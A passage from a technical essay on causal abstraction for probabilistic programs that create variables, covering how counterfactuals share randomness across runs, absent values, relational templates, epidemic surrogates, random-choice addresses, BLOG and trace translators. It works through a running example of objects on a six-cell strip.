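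The failure causes a problem for abstraction. The rule that derives ω from the abstraction map τ depends only on which states agree with an intervention. The state in which Bea and Cam both help agrees with "B = 1", but holding B at 1 rules that state out. Interchange interventions have the same problem. If we copy B = 1 from another run into the run where both neighbours help, the value of B stays the same, but Cam now stays at home.

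### When programs and structural equations agree

Ibeling and Icard identify a class of programs for which none of this happens. They work with an infinite list of variables and require four things of a program:

- It writes each variable at most once and never erases it.
- It is functional, meaning that holding variables at the values they would have had anyway changes nothing.
- It is monotone, meaning that some computable rule gives every variable a time, and variables influence only those with later times.
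- It has a solution under every computable intervention, meaning that every variable on the list eventually receives a value.

In computable structural equation models, variables also have times. Each mechanism depends only on variables with earlier times, and one algorithm can compute all the mechanisms. A variable may depend on an unlimited number of others, but computing its value in any given case requires looking at only finitely many of them.

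By the theorem, every program of this kind has a computable structural equation model with the same solution under every computable intervention, and every such model has a matching program. The theorem covers deterministic models, but it extends to probabilistic ones if we fix the outcomes of the random choices and compare the models for each set of outcomes.

The proof constructs each kind of model from the other. To turn equations into a program, we go through the variables and compute each from its mechanism, skipping any that an intervention has already set. If a calculation needs an earlier variable that has no value yet, we compute that one first. To turn a program into equations, we define the mechanism for X as the value the program writes for X when all other variables are held at the given values. This works only if holding the other variables at their own values does not change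 the outcome, which is why the program has to be functional. Bea and Cam's program is neither functional nor monotone. It is not monotone because B influences E, which influences C, which influences D, which influences B.

The high-level program for the strip can meet the conditions because each length depends only on earlier variables and its own random number. We would have to make the program write "undefined" for the lengths of objects that do not exist, and add a rule for interventions that require more cells than the strip has.

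Programs in this class can be legitimate targets for an abstraction map because, by the theorem, each high-level intervention has one definite result for each outcome of the random choices, and composition holds. Ibeling and Icard also give a complete set of axioms for what would happen under interventions in these models. We can replace the program with structural equations over an infinite list of variables and apply the definitions of Geiger and colleagues, which allow infinite lists.

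However, the two models in the theorem have the same variables, so it doesn't cover how a coarse model relates to a finer one. It also represents creating a variable as changing a value. For example, Ibeling and Icard's list might include the position of the 77th aircraft, with the value "undefined" if there are fewer than 77. An intervention can then give the 77th aircraft a position when there are only five aircraft, which is the same problem as with the seventh student. The theorem also doesn't establish which high-level intervention matches "fill cell 3", or whether L₁ describes the same object before and after the intervention.

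The conditions can also be hard to check. Icard proves that if one variable directly influences another, a search through pairs of interventions will eventually detect the influence, but that no procedure can always establish that there is none. We may therefore be unable to confirm that an arbitrary program is monotone, and would have to write the program so that the order is obvious.

### Sharing randomness between two runs

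A counterfactual question involves two runs, the actual one and the one that would have happened. Wang, Stein and colleagues, in *Typed Abstractions for Causal Probabilistic Programming*, use the example of a car that starts if it has fuel (probability 0.8) and a working battery (0.9). The car did not start this morning. Would it have started if somebody had refuelled it last night? It would have if the battery was working, and the probability that it was, given that the car failed to start, is (0.9 × 0.2)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 9/14, or about 64%. This answer requires both runs to have the same battery. If the second run drew a new battery, the answer would be 90% regardless of this morning's failure.

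Three programming languages share randomness in different ways. *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares, Koppel and colleagues, 2021) presents Omega, in which every random variable is a function of a single point that holds all the randomness. In one example, a player picks a number, the computer draws one from 0 to 6, and the player wins if the two differ by at most 1. A player picked 1 and lost, so the computer drew 3, 4, 5 or 6. If the player had picked 4, three of those four draws would have won, so the probability of winning would have been 3/4.

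Omega intervenes on a variable by retroactively changing its definition. It stores definitions instead of values and computes values only when needed, so it can replace the definition of x and recompute everything that depends on x, directly or indirectly. This works only if the variable has a name that can be used at the place in the program where we want to intervene, and created variables often have none. For example, in a simulation of a diabetic patient, a recursive function creates the patient's state at each moment, and the rest of the program can't refer to those states by name. Tavares and colleagues solved this by passing each new state through an extra function that normally leaves it unchanged. They could then intervene on that function, for instance to make the patient eat more at a chosen time.

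The second language, MultiVerse (Perov, Graham and colleagues, 2019), works with samples. It generates many possible versions of the actual run and weights them by how well they fit the evidence. In each version, it then forces the chosen variable to its new value, keeps everything that does not depend on that variable, and recomputes or redraws the rest. Redrawing can discard information about the noise. In one of the paper's models, Y is the sum of X, Z and random noise, which have mean 0 and standard deviations of 1, 1 and 2. If we observe Y = 6, the best estimates are 1 for X, 1 for Z and 4 for the noise, so we should expect Y to have been 5 if Z had been 0. But if the program draws Y in one step from a normal distribution centred on X + Z, MultiVerse has no separate noise variable to keep. It redraws Y, and the expected value is 1. Perov and colleagues therefore provide versions of the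 random procedures that record their noise separately.

ChiRho, the third language, follows the actual and counterfactual runs at once. When the program reaches an intervention, the variable splits into an actual and a counterfactual value, and later calculations use both. Basis, which develops ChiRho, also provides options for keeping only one of the two runs or following every combination of several interventions. According to Basis' *Design Notes*, a random choice that depends on the split variable gets independent noise in each run by default, but the user can rewrite the choice so that the runs share the noise. The *Exogenation Design Document*, an informal proposal for automating this rewrite, gives two programs whose variables have the same probabilities but whose counterfactuals differ in ChiRho, because only one program keeps its noise separate. A high-level program can therefore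 match the strip's probabilities perfectly and still get its counterfactuals wrong.

### What randomness a new variable should receive

A variable that exists only in the counterfactual run has no actual value to copy. In one race described by Icard, the hare jumped one place at the first step, stayed put at the second, and caught up at position 4 with a jump of three at the third. If it had not moved at the first step, the same later moves would have taken it only to position 3, and the race would have gone on to a fourth step that the actual race did not have. Nothing we observed bears on the hare's fourth move, so Icard's program samples a new value for it, and the hare catches up at that step with probability 3/14.

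MultiVerse does the same when an intervention sends a program down a branch it did not take in the actual run. Perov and colleagues point out that in a structural equation model, we might expect the program to have drawn the random values for both branches at the start and used whichever it needed. For a single counterfactual question, the two methods give the same probabilities if the unused value is independent of everything in the actual run, because the evidence then doesn't change that value's distribution.

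Reserving random numbers and drawing new ones can give different results when we compare several counterfactuals. Suppose three students came to the exam, and we consider what would have happened with four and with five. If the program reserves a random number for each possible student, student 4 brings a pencil in both cases or in neither. If it draws new numbers in each case, and students bring pencils with probability 0.1, student 4 does the same thing in both cases with probability only 0.82. Reserving numbers seems better if "student 4" means the same person both times, but the program's numbering alone does not guarantee that.

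Fresh draws must also reflect what the variables have in common. If the three students belong to a class whose members rarely bring pencils, the fourth probably does too. A program can represent this by drawing the class's habits once and keeping them in the counterfactual run, where only the noise specific to student 4 should be new.

New variables can also change the values of old ones. The exam program might read its random numbers from a list in order, using the first three for the students' pencils and the fourth to decide whether the exam is hard. With eight students, the fourth number decides whether student 4 has a pencil, and the ninth decides whether the exam is hard. Adding students could then make the exam hard for no reason. Tavares and colleagues solve this problem by tying the identity of each random choice to the structure of the program, so the choice about the exam keeps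 the same random number however many students there are. MultiVerse assumes by default that the number of random choices is fixed, and users whose programs can take different paths must label the choices themselves. ChiRho's paired values work most directly when both runs execute the same instructions, and these runs do not, because one loops over three students and the other over eight.

When a program summarizes another system, even a sensible random draw for a new variable may be wrong, because the low-level state already determines the variable's value. Filling cell 3 of the empty strip creates a single object of length 1, which vanishes at the next step. If we match this intervention with "set N to 1" and let the program draw the length, the object has length 1 with probability 6/21, so the program gives it a 15/21 probability of surviving.

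Adding an object can also change the lengths of existing objects in the high-level program. Filling cell 5 of 110000 adds an object of length 1 and leaves the first object's length at 2. But in the high-level program L₁ depends on N, because long objects are less likely when there are more objects, so setting N to 2 can change L₁. To match the strip, ω would have to set N to 2, L₁ to 2 and L₂ to 1, which leaves M as the only variable for the program to predict.

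## Keeping the list of variables fixed with absent values, templates or totals

We can keep the standard definitions if we write the high-level program so that it never creates a variable. We can list every variable that could exist and give the unused ones an absent value, ⊥. We can also write each mechanism once for a whole kind of object, or drop the objects and keep only totals.

### A sorting program with blanks

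Geiger and colleagues use absent values to model bubble sort, which sorts a list of numbers by passing through it repeatedly. Each pass compares the first two numbers, puts the smaller one in the first place, carries the larger one on to compare with the third, and continues this way to the end of the list. The procedure stops when a pass changes nothing.

A list can have any length and may need any number of passes, so the model has infinitely many variables. For each place in each pass, one variable holds the number in that place, another holds the number carried onward, and a third records the comparison. Any variable can also have the value ⊥, which is like a blank square on a Turing machine's tape. To sort 3, 2, 1, we set the first three input variables to those numbers and leave the rest at ⊥.

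| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 2 | 1 | ⊥ |
| After one pass | 2 | 1 | 3 | ⊥ |
| After two passes | 1 | 2 | 3 | ⊥ |
| After three passes | 1 | 2 | 3 | ⊥ |

The published rules need a small correction to produce this table. They make a place blank whenever the next place is blank, so every pass would lose the last number. We can fix this by adding a rule that puts the carried number at the end of the list. Every mechanism in such a model needs a rule for absent inputs, and it is easy to choose the wrong one.

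Geiger and colleagues then simplify the model in three steps. They first drop the comparisons and the carried numbers, so that each row follows directly from the row above. The new number in each place is the smaller of the old number in the next place and the largest old number up to and including this place. The last place takes the largest old number.

For each place, the second step merges everything that happens after the input into one variable, whose value is an infinite history. In this example, the history of place 1 is 2, 1, 1, … and that of place 2 is 1, 2, 2, …. Every pass compares numbers from both places, so each history depends on the other and the model now contains a cycle. The third step replaces each history with the value it settles on. The final model turns an unsorted list into a sorted one, and it covers lists of every length because the history of an unused place settles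 on ⊥.

This summary is correct for interventions on the input, but not for interventions partway through. If somebody changes the 2 in place 1 to a 7 after the first pass, the row becomes 7, 1, 3, and the list ends up as 1, 3, 7. But changing one entry in a history leaves every final value possible, so the usual rule for deriving ω maps the change to no high-level intervention beyond setting the input, and the high-level model still predicts 1, 2, 3.

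### Setting an absent variable, or making a present one absent

With absent values, τ always outputs a total setting, so the standard definitions apply, as they do to the structural equations in Ibeling and Icard's theorem. But these definitions also let any listed variable take any of its values, which causes the same kind of problem as the seventh student in the exam program.

In the sorting model, we could set place 5 to the number 4 while place 4 is blank (⊥). The procedure never carries a number past a blank, so the number 4 disappears after one pass. Setting place 2 of the list 3, 2, 1 to ⊥ deletes the 1 as well as the 2, because the procedure treats the first blank as the end of the list. To remove only the 2, we have to set place 2 to 1 and place 3 to ⊥.

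In the strip example, removing the first object from 110110 leaves 000110. N falls from 2 to 1 and L₂ becomes ⊥, but L₁ is still 2, because the program numbers objects from the left and the remaining object is now the first. Setting L₁ to ⊥ and leaving L₂ at 2 would give a high-level state that matches no strip. So what it means to make a variable absent depends on how we named the variables.

We could forbid the awkward interventions. Halpern and Peters (2022), in *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables*, generalise structural equation models in a way that makes this possible. Structural equation models, as they define them, have finitely many variables with finitely many values each, so they cannot represent the temperature of a room at every moment of a day. A generalised model directly assigns a set of possible outcomes to every combination of external conditions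 and allowed intervention, without specifying mechanisms. The allowed interventions are part of the signature, and the formal language has no formulas about any others.

For the strip program, we could allow only interventions that set N and all the lengths together to compatible values. But the set of allowed interventions is fixed in advance, so we could not allow "set L₂ to 3" only when there are at least two objects. If the model assigned this intervention no outcome when there is only one object, it would fail the test for an abstraction, because whatever we do to the strip has some outcome.

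Any finite model that allows every intervention and satisfies the usual axioms for structural equations gives the same outcomes as some set of structural equations. Halpern and Peters report that this can fail when a model forbids some interventions. A program that forbids some interventions could therefore satisfy every axiom even though no set of structural equations would reproduce its behaviour.

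### Why absent values do not give the strip an alignment

Six cells can hold at most three objects, so a finite list of variables is enough for the strip: N, M and the lengths L₁, L₂ and L₃, where any of the lengths can be ⊥. The resulting model still cannot be a constructive abstraction of the strip because, as before, L₁ depends on every cell. Filling any one cell of the empty strip changes L₁ from ⊥ to 1 and N from 0 to 1, so L₁ and N would each need all six cells in their group, but groups may not overlap.

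An invertible re-description, of the kind researchers use on neural networks, doesn't help either. Suppose a re-description of the strip had separate groups for N and L₁. We could then combine the values of N's group in the empty strip with the values of L₁'s group in 111000. The result would describe a strip with no objects whose first object has length 3, which is impossible.

The heated room did not have this problem because the link between heaters and warmth is causal. Somebody can produce the unusual combination of two heaters and a cold room by opening the windows. No intervention can break the link between N and L₁, because that link holds by definition.

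An exact transformation is still possible if the allowed interventions either set all six starting cells or do nothing. The map ω matches each whole-strip intervention with the high-level intervention that sets N and the lengths to their values in that strip. For example, 110110 maps to N = 2, L₁ = 2, L₂ = 2 and L₃ = ⊥, and M is 2 on both sides. The 64 whole-strip interventions map to 21 high-level ones: 1 with no objects, 6 with one, 10 with two and 4 with three. No whole-strip intervention is part of another, so ω preserves order. Without an intervention, the two sides agree because the program draws N and the lengths with the right probabilities.

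This satisfies Rubenstein and colleagues' definition. Geiger and colleagues also require τ to cover every high-level setting, including N = 0 with L₁ = 3. We can meet that requirement by replacing N and the lengths with one variable whose value is the whole list of lengths, such as (2, 1, 1). If we also replace M with a second list, for the strip one step later, we get a constructive abstraction. The first list's group is the six cells at the start, and the second list's group is the six cells one step later. The mechanism produces the second list by deleting every 1 from the first.

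However, this model has no variables for individual objects, so an intervention has to replace the whole scene. The test checks only the deletion rule and still does not cover filling cell 3.

### One mechanism for each kind of object

A long list of variables also makes it hard to see what they have in common. Every object in the strip survives if its length is at least 2, however many objects there are. Relational causal models define such a rule once for a kind of object and apply it to whichever objects a situation contains. Lee and Honavar (2015), in *Lifted Representation of Relational Causal Models Revisited*, give the example of a company in which a product's success depends on the competence of the employees who develop it. If Quinn and Roger develop a laptop, the rule produces a causal graph with an arrow from each developer's competence to the laptop's success. If a third person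 joins them, the rule adds a third arrow.

Researchers call the objects and their relationships a skeleton, and the resulting causal graph a ground graph. One set of rules produces many ground graphs, so researchers summarise them all in a lifted graph. They should be able to use it to work out which variables are independent for every skeleton.

Lee and Honavar found that the standard lifted graph misrepresents some ground graphs. Its nodes stand for routes through the relationships, such as "the competence of the people who work on the same products as this employee". Two routes can lead to the same object, so the graph has extra nodes for objects at the end of both. By the standard definition, each extra node has every arrow that either route has.

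In the counterexample, an object at the end of the first route can influence a certain effect, but not if the second route also ends at that object. The second route leads to an object on the way to the effect, and tracing the influence back from the effect would mean visiting this intermediate object twice, which the rules forbid. The lifted graph has an arrow for the influence in this case, although no ground graph contains it.

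Lee and Honavar's revised definition includes the arrow only if some skeleton contains both the influence and the overlap. The revised graph still misses some independences that hold in every skeleton, but they argue that it is accurate enough for learning some causal directions from data. The original mistake resembles the problem with N and L₁ because both summaries combine two facts that are possible separately but not together.

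Templates can also simplify the abstraction, because one rule for merging values can apply to every object of a kind. In an example from *Abstracting Probabilistic Models* (Belle, 2018), any student with a low IQ who takes an easy course is equally likely to get a grade of 7, 8, 9 or 10. If we merge 7 and 8 into "OK" and 9 and 10 into "good", each merged grade has probability 1/2 for every such student and course.

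Merging kinds of object is harder. Belle considers a catalogue in which 90% of computer science courses are hard and 80% of physics courses are easy. If we merge the two kinds into "science", the share of hard courses depends on how many courses of each kind there are. The merged rule would have to change whenever somebody added a course, which defeats the purpose of a template.

Luttermann, Hartwig and colleagues (2024), in *Lifted Causal Inference in Relational Domains*, define interventions for models of this kind. In their example, training programmes improve employees' competence, which raises a company's revenue. With four employees and two programmes, the written-out model has 15 variables and 22 factors, the numerical rules that connect them. The lifted version needs only four of each, because only the number of competent employees matters, not which ones they are.

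Training Bob separates him from the group, but the model can still treat the other three as interchangeable, which saves a lot of computation. When Luttermann and colleagues varied the number of employees from 8 to 4,096, computing time grew exponentially for two ordinary methods but not for theirs.

Neither Lee and Honavar nor Luttermann and colleagues define an intervention that changes which objects exist. Lee and Honavar take the skeleton as given, while Luttermann and colleagues fix a finite set of objects in advance and intervene on those objects' variables. To model hiring a fifth employee, we would have to switch to another model with the same rules and a longer list of people. The definitions don't specify how the two models are related, for example whether Bob should be as competent in the second as in the first. We could add a variable for whether each potential employee works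 at the company, but then the other variables of everyone who doesn't would need absent values.

### Keeping only totals

We can avoid created variables entirely if we don't need to know about particular objects. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) tries this with an epidemic. Its agent-based simulator, a program that simulates each individual separately, places individuals in the cells of a square grid. Each individual is susceptible, infected or recovered. At each step, each infected neighbour infects a susceptible individual with probability α, so with two infected neighbours and α = 0.2, the chance of infection is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. Infected individuals may recover, and recovered ones may become susceptible again. A lockdown sets α to 0 for five steps.

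The high-level model is a surrogate, which stands in for the simulator and takes less computation to run. The abstraction map keeps only the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered individuals at each step. Dyer and colleagues compared three surrogates: the standard differential equations for an epidemic, a neural network, and a network that takes the equations' output as its input. They also learned part of ω, using another network to translate the simulator's three probabilities into the surrogate's own parameters. Training minimised the average difference between the two sides of the abstraction equation over randomly drawn interventions.

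They trained each surrogate in two ways, each using 1,000 simulator runs. One set of runs varied only the initial share of infected individuals and the three probabilities. The other also included lockdowns that began between steps 5 and 10. The table gives the mean squared error on 1,000 new runs, in arbitrary units, as the median of five repeats.

| Surrogate | Tests with lockdowns, trained with them | Tests with lockdowns, trained without | Tests without lockdowns, trained with them | Tests without lockdowns, trained without |
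|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations only | 8.2 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 4.4 |
| Network only | 3.5 | 49.4 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Equations and network | 3.4 | 18.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Surrogates trained without lockdowns were much worse at predicting the effects of lockdowns, even if they were accurate otherwise. In one example, a lockdown at step 7 reduced infections in the simulator, but the combined surrogate trained without lockdowns predicted a temporary rise. Training with lockdowns made the two surrogates with networks slightly less accurate on ordinary runs. The surrogate with only equations lost much more accuracy, probably because training could adjust only ω, and no single translation of the parameters suited runs both with and without lockdowns.

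These are averages over interventions, so the error for a particular intervention could be much larger. The team also tested only interventions that affect the whole population, and the totals would be less reliable if somebody chose which individuals to infect. Two infected individuals far apart on the grid have eight susceptible neighbours in total, but two adjacent ones have only six. With α = 0.1, the expected number of new infections at the next step is 0.8 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, although both start with the same totals.

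The simulator has a fixed number of individuals, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when individuals come and go. But the list of variables would not have to change, because the same three totals describe a population of any size.

Totals also work for the strip if we want to predict only M and intervene only on the whole strip. Let K be the number of objects of length 1. These are the objects that vanish, so M = N − K for a strip of any length with any number of objects. The two totals N and K can therefore replace the whole list of lengths.

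The totals don't determine what filling cell 3 does. In both 110110 and 110011, N is 2 and K is 0, but filling cell 3 merges the two objects in the first strip and only lengthens one of them in the second. We also can't work out from the totals which objects survive. In both 110001 and 100011, N is 2 and K is 1, so one object survives, but it is the left one in the first strip and the right one in the second. This doesn't matter if we only need the number of survivors, but studying a particular object requires a model that represents it separately and a way to recognise it after an intervention.

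## When a created variable in one run is the same as a variable in another

A counterfactual about a particular object compares two runs, so it needs a rule for identifying that object in the second run. The rule defines a counterpart relation, which links objects or variables in one run to whatever stands for them in the other. In a model with a fixed list of variables, each variable is its own counterpart. A program that creates variables usually names them and treats variables with the same name as counterparts, so the answer to a counterfactual can depend on how the program chooses names.

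### Naming objects by order or by place

The strip program numbers objects from left to right. In 000110, the only object is in cells 4 and 5, and it is number 1. Filling cell 1 gives 100110. The act doesn't touch the old object, but that object is now number 2. If objects with the same number were counterparts, the act would have shortened object 1 from length 2 to length 1 and created another object of length 2.

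We could instead name each object after its first cell. The object in cells 4 and 5 is then "object 4" both before and after we fill cell 1. But if we fill cell 3 instead, we get 001110, where the object starts at cell 3. By this rule, object 4 has vanished and object 3 has appeared, although we only made an object one cell longer. Naming objects after their last cell causes the same problem when we fill cell 6.

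A six-cell strip has 192 ways to fill one empty cell, because each of the six cells is empty in 32 states. Numbering objects from the left gives an untouched object a new number in 38 of these cases. Naming each object by its first cell never renames an untouched object, but in 48 cases it renames an object that has only grown to the left.

In another 32 cases, two objects merge. Filling cell 3 of 110110 joins object 1 to object 4, and the result is object 1 because it starts at cell 1. If we had named objects by their last cells, the right-hand object would have kept its name. Both objects have length 2 and touch the filled cell, so the choice of which name to keep is arbitrary.

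A rule based on names gives each object at most one counterpart. We could instead link objects that share a cell, which handles growth in both directions and links both old objects to the merged one. But adding up the lengths of the two objects' counterparts would then count the same five cells twice. This rule can also fail when an object moves. If we shifted the object in 110000 two cells to the right, it would share no cells with the original.

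### Addresses of random choices

Probabilistic programs need names for their random choices even when nobody asks a counterfactual question. Many inference methods explore the possible runs by changing one random choice, running the program again, and deciding whether to keep the new run. They save work by reusing the old values of the other choices, so they need a way to match old values to choices in the new run.

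In *Lightweight Implementations of Probabilistic Programming Languages Via Transformational Compilation*, Wingate, Stuhlmueller and Goodman (2011) name each random choice by its position in the run and store its value in a database under that name. According to Probabilistic Effects' notes on the method, *Lightweight Implementations of Probabilistic Programming Languages*, when the program reaches a random choice, it works out the choice's name and looks it up. If it finds a value from the right kind of distribution, it uses that value. Otherwise, it draws a new one and stores it.

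In the notes' example, a loop runs 1,000 times. Each pass draws a number between 0 and 1, then draws a second number from a bell curve if the first was above 0.5, or from a gamma distribution if it wasn't. Every run makes 2,000 random choices, but they come from only three places in the code, so each choice's name must include the pass as well as the place. Suppose we change the first number on pass 7 from 0.8 to 0.3. The program then needs a gamma value for pass 7, finds none in the database, and draws one. The other 1,998 choices keep their values. Numbering the choices in order would be less reliable. In the exam program, for example, adding students could then make the exam hard.

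A name that identifies a variable across runs is usually called an address. *Automating Involutive MCMC using Probabilistic and Differentiable Programming* (2020) describes a run as a dictionary that gives the value at each address. Two runs can have different sets of addresses, and the addresses they share connect them.

In some languages, users write the addresses themselves. *Static Factorisation of Probabilistic Programs With User-Labelled Sample Statements and While Loops* (2025) covers programs that can compute these addresses as they run and create an unlimited number of variables. It shows how to find the dependencies between choices without running the program. These dependencies help determine which choices a change could affect, but the user still decides what it means for the same address to appear in two runs.

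An invented addition to the strip example shows how much the labels matter. Suppose each object is red or blue with equal probability. One program goes through the objects from left to right and draws a colour for each. Another goes through the cells and draws a colour whenever a cell begins an object. Any given coloured strip has the same probability under both programs. Suppose the actual strip is 000110 and its object is red. The table shows the probability that the object in cells 4 and 5 would still be red if we filled another cell and reused the stored choices.

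| Act | Colours drawn object by object | Colours drawn cell by cell |
|---|---|---|
| Fill cell 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Fill cell 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Fill cell 6 | 1 | 1 |

When we fill cell 1, the object-by-object program gives the stored red to the new object and draws another colour for the old one. When we fill cell 3, the cell-by-cell program finds no stored colour for an object that begins there.

Either program could be right. If every cell has hidden paint and an object takes the colour of its first cell, filling cell 3 could turn the object blue. If somebody paints the objects from left to right using a row of paint pots in order, filling cell 1 would give the first pot to the new object. An address encodes a causal assumption about which source of randomness a choice uses. It doesn't establish that two objects are the same, since in both cases the object in cells 4 and 5 can change colour and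 still be the same object.

The naming scheme matters less for inference. According to Probabilistic Effects' notes, the scheme affects how the search moves through the possible runs, but if the method computes its acceptance probabilities correctly, a poor scheme only slows the search. However, *Problems of the Lightweight Implementation of Probabilistic Programming* (2015) reports that common rewrites that should preserve a program's meaning can drastically change its behaviour under Wingate and colleagues' technique.

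### BLOG and the radar screen

Even within a single run, it can be unclear which object on a radar screen is which. *BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) presents a language for models in which the number of objects is unknown and several observations may come from the same object. *Introduction to BLOG Syntax* (Milch, 2007) gives a radar model as an example.

The model first draws the number of aircraft. Each aircraft's state, its position and velocity, depends on its state one time step earlier. At each step, an aircraft may produce a blip, depending on its state, and there may also be false alarms. A real blip gives the approximate position of its aircraft. The number of blips depends on the states of the aircraft, so the model can't create all the objects first and choose their properties afterwards.

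BLOG records what generated each object. In Wu's seminar slides, *BLOG* (2009), one blip's name consists of its type, its source (aircraft 2), its time (8) and the number 1, which means it is the first blip that aircraft 2 produced at time 8. This is naming by origin, but the origin is a cause instead of a place. An extra false alarm doesn't change the name, though it might if we numbered blips in the order they appeared on the screen. The aircraft have only numbers, because nothing in the model generates them.

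The observer can't see these names. If the screen shows four blips at time 8, the observer can call them Blip1 to Blip4. BLOG treats these labels as random picks from the blips at that time, with no blip picked twice. The observer can then calculate the probability that two blips came from the same aircraft.

Milch's simpler example of an urn shows how such a calculation works. Each ball is blue or green with equal probability. We draw a ball, note its colour, put it back, and draw again, with a 20% chance of misreading the colour each time. If there are two balls, the chance of drawing the same one twice is 1/2. Suppose both draws looked blue. The probability of seeing blue twice is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34 if we drew the same ball, and 0.5² = 0.25 if they were different balls. The probability that it was the same ball is therefore 0.34/(0.34 + 0.25), or about 58%.

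We can use evidence to settle whether two blips came from the same aircraft, because there is a fact about where they came from, but we can't use radar readings to work out which aircraft in an imagined run is the counterpart of an actual one. None of BLOG's six kinds of statement performs an intervention, but we can add interventions by holding the number of aircraft at a new value and reusing the other random choices. Raising the number from five to ten then keeps aircraft 1 to 5 and adds five more.

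Lowering the number of aircraft from five to four removes aircraft 5. Suppose exactly one pair of the five was dangerously close. The aircraft are numbered arbitrarily, so aircraft 5 belongs to that pair with probability 2/5, and the danger remains with probability 3/5. Lowering the number by one is therefore equivalent to removing an aircraft at random. To ask about a particular aircraft, we have to identify it some other way, for instance as the source of Blip1.

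### Stating the correspondence explicitly

A trace translator turns a run of one program into a run of another by an explicit rule. To build one, we specify which random choices in the two programs correspond, so counterparts need not have the same name. *Incremental inference for probabilistic programs* (Cusumano-Towner, Bichsel and colleagues, 2018) introduced translators to save computation. Somebody who edits a program after sampling from it can adapt the old samples instead of sampling from scratch, which can be orders of magnitude faster, depending on how similar the programs are.

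*Trace Translators*, part of the documentation for the probabilistic programming system Gen, gives an example in which different runs contain different variables. One program flips a fair coin. On heads it draws a number x from a bell curve, and on tails it picks option 1 with probability 0.3 or option 2 with probability 0.7. The other program picks k from 1 to 4, each equally likely, and draws a positive number y only if k is 1 or 2.

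The translator sets y to the absolute value of x and uses the sign of x to choose between k = 1 and k = 2. It turns options 1 and 2 into k = 3 and k = 4. The match is one-to-one, but 15% of translated runs have k = 3, while 25% of the second program's own runs do. An inference method can correct for this by weighting each translated run that has k = 3 by 5/3.

Translators can also connect models with different amounts of detail. In another of Gen's examples, one program picks a point in a square and the other picks a cell of a 10 × 10 grid. The point (0.37, 0.82) lies in column 4 and row 9. Many points share a cell, so the translator adds a random choice on the coarse side for the position within the cell, which is (0.07, 0.02) for this point. The same method works for the strip. Given two objects of length 2, the cells could be 110110, 110011 or 011011, so an extra choice among these three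 recovers the strip. Here the translator contains an abstraction map τ and a way to fill in the detail τ leaves out.

A translator can represent a merger without specifying which object survives. It can read the lengths of both objects in 110110 and write a single length of 5. To make this reversible, it also has to record which cell was empty, because the object in 111110 splits into a different pair of lengths depending on whether cell 2, 3 or 4 is emptied. *Incremental Density Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference* (2026) goes further towards treating changes between runs as entities in their own right, by deriving a space of possible changes from the structure of the program.

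However, a translator can preserve every probability and still match the wrong variables. Suppose a program draws colours for two objects, and we translate one run of it into another. One translator copies each object's colour to the same object, and another swaps the two colours. Both preserve all the probabilities. But if the first object is red and the second is blue in the original run, the first object stays red under one translator and becomes blue under the other. According to Gen's documentation, translations need not be intuitive. For a counterfactual, we need a reason to prefer one translator, such as knowing that each object carries its own paint.

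### Doing without names

If names are arbitrary, one option is to ask only questions whose answers don't depend on them. Objects are exchangeable if swapping their names leaves every probability unchanged. Milch requires the rules for random choices in BLOG to treat unknown objects as exchangeable. A rule may pick any ball with equal probability, or favour blue balls, but it can't favour ball 3. It can distinguish between objects that the modeller has named in advance, such as two particular cities.

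Many causal questions can be answered without naming particular variables. Ibeling and Icard give the example of whether the radar would miss at least one aircraft if there were more than 100. If it detects each aircraft independently with probability 0.99, it would miss at least one of 101 with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰¹, or about 64%, whichever aircraft they are.

Exchangeable objects need not be independent. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite sequence of exchangeable variables behaves as if somebody first drew a hidden common factor and then drew each variable independently, given that factor. This justifies drawing a class's habits once and then each student's behaviour separately, provided there is no limit on the number of students. The strip can hold only a limited number of objects. When it has two, their lengths are exchangeable and either can be 4, but two objects of length 4 wouldn't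 fit. Independent draws from a shared distribution would sometimes make both lengths 4, so no hidden factor can reproduce the strip's probabilities.

Computer scientists have a formal theory of fresh names, which are names a program has not used yet. Programs can check whether two names are equal but can't do anything else with them, such as checking which is larger. The theory defines the support of a result as the smallest set of names the result depends on, so renaming anything outside this set leaves the result unchanged. In the strip, the number of surviving objects has an empty support, while the length of a particular object depends on that object's name. The theory also guarantees that it doesn't matter in which order a program creates two fresh names, or whether it creates a name it never uses, while numbering objects from the left doesn't guarantee either property.

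Fresh names remove accidental differences between runs, but they don't determine which objects are counterparts. Suppose we empty cell 1 and fill cell 6 of 110010, which gives 010011. Before the change, the left object has length 2 and the right object has length 1. Afterwards, the lengths are swapped. If we can rename the objects in each run separately, the change makes no difference, because both runs have one object of each length and one object that survives the next step. But if objects that share a cell are counterparts, the change makes the left object vanish instead of surviving, and the right object survive instead of vanishing.

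Descriptions such as "the longest object" don't solve this problem, because the longest object is on the left in one run and on the right in the other. We have to decide whether to apply the description separately in each run, or to apply it only in the actual run and then follow that object into the other run.

If we always rename both runs in the same way, the names stay arbitrary but we keep the counterparts. We can then count how many of the objects that survived would have vanished after the change, without naming any. With the shared-cell rule, the answer is one. If we rename the runs separately, the answer could be zero or one, and we can recover only facts about each run as a whole, such as the number of survivors or the distribution of lengths.

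## Consistency conditions for alignments that depend on the state

A counterpart rule lets us follow an object through an intervention. To test whether a program is a correct summary, we also need to know which low-level variables correspond to each object. In the strip, these change whenever an object grows, shrinks or merges, so we let the alignment depend on the low-level state. No published definition does this in general. The definition and list of conditions below are new, though most of the conditions are adapted from published ones.

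### Groups that vary with the state

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that an exact transformation alone does not tie high-level variables to low-level ones. We therefore still need an alignment to locate each object in the strip.

An example from Beckers and Halpern shows how a fixed alignment can fail where a varying one works. We can picture it as two lamps, each with its own switch, and a master switch that turns on both. The high-level model has one variable for each lamp. Both lamps depend on the master switch, so no fixed division of the switches gives each lamp its own group.

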